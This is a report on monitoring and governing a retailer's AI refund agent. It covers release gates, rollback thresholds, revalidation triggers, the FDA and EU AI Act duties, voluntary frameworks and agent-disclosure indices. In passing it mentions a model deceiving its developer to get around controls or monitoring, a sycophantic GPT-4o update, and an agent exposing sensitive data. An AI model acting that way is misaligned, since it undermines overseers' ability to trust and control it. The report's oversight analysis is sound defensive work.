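| Limited release, to 3% of customers, with staff approving every refund | Test runs, and a rehearsal of switching the agent off | No refund attempted before an identity check in 300 varied runs | Head of customer service, with the fraud team's agreement |
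| Wider release | Live cases from the limited release | At least 92% of 1,000 graded cases correct, and no unchecked attempt in 3,000 cases | The same two people |
| Update | Old and new versions run on the same cases | No important group of cases clearly worse | Product manager |
| Restriction | One confirmed breach of a fixed rule | Any payment that gets past the identity check | Whoever is on call, without asking anyone |
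| Rollback | A rise in errors that began with an update | An alarm on the control chart, confirmed by reading traces | On-call engineer, who tells the product manager afterwards |
| Revalidation | A dated record of changes | Any change on a written list, or six months since the last full test | Someone outside the product team |
| Retirement | Costs of errors and supervision, and the supplier's plans | Three months in which staff would have done the work more cheaply, or no supported model that passes the tests | Head of customer service |

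The limited and wider releases differ mainly in the strength of the evidence. Three hundred runs without an unchecked refund put the rate of such refunds below about 1%, which is acceptable while staff approve each payment. Three thousand cases without one lower that bound to about 0.1%. The 92% threshold on graded cases allows for chance, since an agent that gets 920 of 1,000 cases right could have a true rate of a little over 90%.

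A single event can justify a restriction, but a rollback usually needs evidence of a pattern. *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey by Mirto and colleagues of research on validating agents, separates the decision to block an action from the statistical question of how often the agent would repeat it. A system should stop a dangerous action immediately, however rarely such actions occur. In the survey's invented example, an industrial agent makes two unsafe recommendations out of 25. The observed rate is 8%, but even if the recommendations were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%. The system should block a third unsafe recommendation without waiting for a more precise estimate.

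On-call staff also need permission to stop the agent before they are sure an alarm is real. The retailer makes about 99 refunds an hour. If it switches off the refund tool, staff can handle an hour's refunds in about five hours of work, which costs around £100 at £20 an hour. If the alarm is real and every refund is wrong, leaving the tool on costs up to £3,760 an hour at £38 per refund. Stopping the tool is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 3% chance that the alarm is real. If the fault affects only one refund in ten, the threshold rises to about 27%.

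Restarting deserves more care. The person who restarts the tool should have evidence that the cause is gone and shouldn't be under pressure to meet a release date. Written thresholds help here too. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had agreed beforehand what such a warning should lead to.

A rollback doesn't recover money the agent has already paid, and the old version may not work with tools that have changed since. If the order database switched from pounds to pence in April, a version from March will misread every price. The retailer should therefore keep at least one earlier version that it regularly tests against current tools. It also needs a plan for running without any agent, in case no earlier version passes.

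To retire the agent, the retailer has to switch off the model, pass open cases to staff, and keep the records it may need for later disputes. It also has to cancel the agent's access to payment and customer systems, because an unused agent that can still pay refunds is a security risk.

### When old test results expire

Test results apply to a particular agent working in particular conditions. They become less reliable as either changes, even if the agent never fails a test. Mirto and colleagues identify three kinds of change that should prompt revalidation: changes in the agent's memory or the documents it retrieves, in its tools, and in its surroundings or workload. They argue that a company needs to specify which changes invalidate earlier results, which monitoring signals give enough warning, and which tests to repeat. Otherwise, the company can detect a change but can't tell whether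 the original approval still holds.

For the refund agent, the retailer might use these rules.

| Change | Which earlier result it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The returns policy changes | That the agent gives correct reasons for its decisions | All policy tests, after updating the expected answers |
| The payment tool gets a new reply code | That the agent pays each refund once | Tests of delayed, failed and repeated payments |
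| Gift returns rise from 10% to 25% of cases | The overall success rate | A new graded sample of live cases |
| The agent starts to save notes about customers | That one case doesn't affect the next | Sequences of cases from the same customer |
| The supplier replaces the model | Nearly all of them | The full set of tests, then a limited release |

A trigger is useful only if the company can tell when it has occurred. The second rule would probably have caught the double refund, but only if the payment company had announced the new code or the retailer's software had flagged an unfamiliar reply.

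Time alone is a poor trigger but a useful backstop. Mirto and colleagues point out that the age of data doesn't establish whether it is valid. In their invented medical example, a policy blocks an agent's advice about medication because the blood test behind it is 105 minutes old and the limit is 60. The same limit would make no sense for a date of birth. Likewise, the retailer might test the identity check every night and the tone of its messages twice a year.

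This part of the survey is the researchers' own proposal, and they did not test whether such triggers prevent failures. They say the numbers in their examples are illustrations, not recommended limits. There is also little published work on the link between monitoring and formal evidence. In the 35 papers they classified as mainly about regulation, they recorded runtime monitoring as an approach only six times.

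### The medical-device precedent

Makers of AI-based medical devices already face this problem, because they often want to improve a model after the regulator has reviewed it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's method. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its broader guidance on managing AI-enabled device software throughout its life is still a draft.

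The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and states the results the update must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. For example, the maker of software that finds lung nodules on scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The maker would commit to a separate set of test scans and a minimum detection rate. The plan would not cover the release of a retrained model that fell below that rate. A change that gave the software a new medical purpose would normally need a new application.

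The retailer could write a similar plan for its refund agent.

| Part | Entry in the retailer's plan |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Newer models from the same supplier; new wording for messages; a replacement policy-search tool |
| Method | Run both versions on 1,000 recent cases and all past failures, then release to 3% of customers for two weeks |
| Required results | No unchecked refund, and no important group of cases clearly worse |
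| Impact | A new model may read short instructions more literally, so test models and instructions together |
| Outside the plan | Refunds above the present limit, exchanges, or saved notes about customers |

With such a plan, the product manager can approve a routine update in days, while a request to raise the refund limit goes back to the people who approved the original release. The plan also prevents a team from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results.

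The FDA's system is a good precedent for agreeing on changes in advance, but it is not evidence that the same approach will work for agents. A device maker normally decides when to change its model, whereas the retailer's supplier may change the model without asking. The FDA reviews the maker's plan, but nobody outside the retailer would review the retailer's plan. Agents also change in more ways than a model that reads scans, and Mirto and colleagues consider it an open question how technical tests can show which of those changes are important.

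### What the law requires

Most companies that run agents have fewer legal duties to monitor them than public discussion might suggest. The table shows the legal position as of early October 2026.

| Rule | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Delayed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | In force since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
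| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers that sign it | Voluntary |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the largest models | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| NIST, ISO/IEC and Singapore frameworks | Any organisation | Voluntary |

The EU's strictest monitoring duties apply to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. A retailer's refund agent would probably not qualify, but an agent that decides which customers may buy on credit probably would. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

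Once these duties apply, Article 72 will require the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data about the system's performance throughout its life. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, which is often not the company that trained the model. A retailer that built its own credit agent on a rented model would be both provider and deployer.

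Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Because the deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, they have little effect unless it is also looking for incidents.

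Article 26 separately requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authority and suspend its use. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Deleting message text after 90 days, as suggested earlier for refunds, would therefore be too soon for a credit agent if the text is part of those logs.

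The Act also treats planned changes similarly to the FDA. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Developers of general-purpose models have different duties. They must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can voluntarily use the code of practice to show that they comply with these duties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus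 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the code's measure on monitoring models after release. These duties don't require developers to monitor a particular retailer's refunds.

Article 50 sets a simpler duty that does apply to the refund agent. Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that for agents this duty should extend beyond the user, for example to someone who receives an agent's email or whose account it changes. The retailer can't yet assume that authorities will share this interpretation, but it would be sensible for the agent to identify itself as AI when it writes to a customer's bank.

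The two US state laws concern much rarer and more serious events than a wrong refund. California's law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's law sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York law's starting date.

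California also requires the largest developers to publish how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require an audit. Even if it did, auditors would need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. An auditor can check "we review every severe alert within an hour" much more easily than "we monitor our agents responsibly".

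### Three voluntary frameworks

For most deployers, voluntary frameworks offer more practical guidance than these laws. The three below complement each other.

| | NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Guidance organised under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage | A standard for how an organisation manages AI, with optional certification | Guidance written specifically for agents |
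| Monitoring | Plans for monitoring after release, including user feedback, incident response and changes | Monitoring of systems in operation, event logs, internal audits and management reviews | Gradual release, followed by continuous testing and monitoring |
| Authority to act | Assigned responsibility for switching off a system that behaves unexpectedly, and a process for retiring it | Defined roles, and a division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers | Named people who remain accountable, with approval required at important points |
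| Limits on the agent | General risk controls | Controls chosen through the organisation's own risk assessment | Limits on tools, data and autonomy, set before release |

The retailer could use NIST's framework to list its risks and decisions, and Singapore's to decide what the agent may do. ISO/IEC 42001 would be most useful if business customers wanted an outside certificate. That certificate would show that the company has a system for managing AI, but not that a given agent makes few mistakes.

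None of the three specifies an acceptable failure rate. That is reasonable, since a rate that is tolerable for refunds would be too high for prescriptions, but it leaves the company to set the rate, which is the hardest choice. Another gap, according to Mirto and colleagues, is that general guidance such as NIST's and ISO's covers lifecycle management without specifying which changes to an agent's memory, tools or workflow should trigger revalidation.

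(Singapore's framework is a different document from the Singapore Consensus, which sets out research priorities.)

### What companies disclose

The AI Agent Index is the best public source on which companies describe their monitoring. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of its 30 agents as of 31 December 2025.

| Topic | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
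| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool records | 6 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it acts by itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results published | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

The figures on stopping are probably the most important for a deployer. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents or withdraw the whole deployment. If the retailer's platform worked that way, stopping refunds would also stop the agent from answering delivery questions, so on-call staff would be more reluctant to stop them.

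Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index (eight for each agent). Business agents had the highest share of missing entries, at 66%. Claude Code had information for all eight entries, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had it for only one. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself and not just its model, although one of the paper's case studies counts two such agents. Staufer told Free Malaysia Today that evaluations need to fit the setting in which people use an agent, and that only the very big AI companies currently do this. The index can't fully support the second claim, because it covers only what companies publish.

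Elsewhere, Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something doesn't exist. They contacted every company, but only four gave substantive comments. They did not test the agents.

Some companies probably monitor their agents without saying so. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents had been running for about five months when the company described it in March 2026, so an index compiled the previous December would probably have missed it. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied on methods such as user feedback and live monitoring, and few such companies would publish the details. A business may also share results with customers under a confidentiality agreement.

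Disclosure doesn't prove that monitoring works, either. HubSpot names the firm that tested Breeze for security weaknesses but publishes neither the methods nor the results. The retailer would do better to ask its supplier for a sample trace, the time staff took to respond to the last ten alerts, and a demonstration of the stop control.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scoring 14. Companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has.

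The fall is partly a result of changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions, made several others harder, and included developers it had not scored before, including Midjourney and xAI. Some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. It obviously still used computing power, so an empty entry shows only that a company has not published the information.

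For the first time, the index includes a group of seven questions on monitoring after release. They cover rewards for finding faults, a process for reporting them, legal protection for outside researchers, security incidents, misuse, cooperation with governments and user feedback. This is useful to know about a supplier, but none of the questions covers how often the model fails in use. Even a developer with full marks might therefore not have told the retailer the failure rate, which is what the retailer most needs to know.

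### Monitoring or limits set beforehand

Some people think companies should rely less on watching agents and more on restricting what they can do. An agent without access to the payment system can't pay the wrong person, however badly it reasons. A fixed limit also takes effect immediately, whereas an alert depends on someone reading, understanding and acting on it. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. They also report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, who review similar alerts, experience burnout.

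Srikumar and Nguyen nevertheless defend monitoring. They accept that limits on agents matter, but argue that a company relying on limits alone assumes it can predict failures, whereas monitoring can reveal the ones it did not expect. They are only partly right, because a cap on the total value of refunds per hour reduces the damage from any overpayment fault, including one nobody predicted. But a cap can't reveal a fault that stays below it, such as an agent that talks customers out of valid claims. It also can't show whether someone has quietly removed another safeguard, as the retailer's engineer did with the identity check.

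The two approaches also make each other more effective. The most the retailer can lose to a sudden fault is roughly

maximum loss = hourly cap × hours until someone stops the agent

With a cap of £5,000 an hour and a response time of two hours, the loss can't exceed £10,000. The retailer could halve this maximum by lowering the cap to £2,500, but it normally pays about £3,760 an hour, so the lower cap would delay many valid refunds. It could instead halve the response time, which requires better alerts and more staff on call.

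Human approval is another kind of limit, and its value depends on the size of the mistakes it prevents. In the earlier sampling example, about 200 of the month's 5,000 refunds above £50 were faulty, as were about 200 of the other 95,000 cases. Suppose the faulty large refunds average £120 and the faulty small ones £25. Suppose also that each approval takes three minutes of staff time at £20 an hour, and that reviewers catch every fault.

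| | Cost of approving every case | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above £50 | £5,000 | £24,000 |
| All other cases | £95,000 | £5,000 |

Requiring approval is clearly worthwhile for large refunds, even if reviewers catch only half the faults. Automatic rules and monitoring a sample are better suited to smaller refunds. The calculation leaves out harm to customers wrongly refused a refund, which could justify more review of refusals.

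This division works less well when an agent's possible actions are hard to list. A refund agent needs perhaps six tools, but a coding agent may need to run almost any command, so tight limits would make it much less useful. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of tools agents use to take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. If companies keep giving agents more of these tools, they will rely more on monitoring. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't compare losses under the two approaches, so the best mix for such agents is still a matter of judgement.

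### Who should pay

Deployers are best placed to know what counts as a failure. Chishti and colleagues argue that deployers should define and test their own requirements because a model's supplier can't anticipate every customer's rules about formats, errors and business decisions. Deployers also choose an agent's permissions and gain from its work, so they would have little reason to avoid risky uses if they paid for none of the monitoring.

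Deployers can't monitor agents well without information from developers. Chishti and colleagues complain that suppliers rarely announce updates in detail, so customers can't tell whether a change in behaviour comes from a new model, a change in the serving system or chance. A developer could publish one notice with little effort, while thousands of customers might each spend days working out what had changed. The developer can also recognise a fault that appears only once at each of a hundred customers, and only the developer can correct the model itself.

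Small deployers are at a disadvantage because the number of cases a comparison needs hardly depends on the size of the business. Detecting the fall from 90% to 85% in the earlier example takes about 680 graded cases per version. That is less than 1% of monthly traffic for the retailer with 100,000 cases. A shop with 1,000 cases a month would have to grade about two thirds of them, and the supplier might change the model again before the shop had enough evidence.

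The agent builder could divide that work among the shops that use its agent. If fifty small shops used the same harness and agreed to share graded cases, each would need to contribute only about 14 per version to detect a fault common to all of them. The pooled cases could still miss a fault in how the agent applies one shop's returns policy, so each shop would need a few tests of its own. The builder would also have to protect customers' data and find a way to compare shops with different rules.

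A sensible division would have each company pay for what it can control. The developer would pay for testing the model, announcing changes and investigating faults that appear across many customers. The builder would pay for complete traces and a control that can stop one tool at a time. The deployer would pay for checking its own rules and reviewing its own cases. Contracts can already divide the work this way, but a small shop has little power to negotiate with a large AI company. That is a good reason to make a few of the suppliers' duties compulsory, starting with notice of changes and access to records after an incident.
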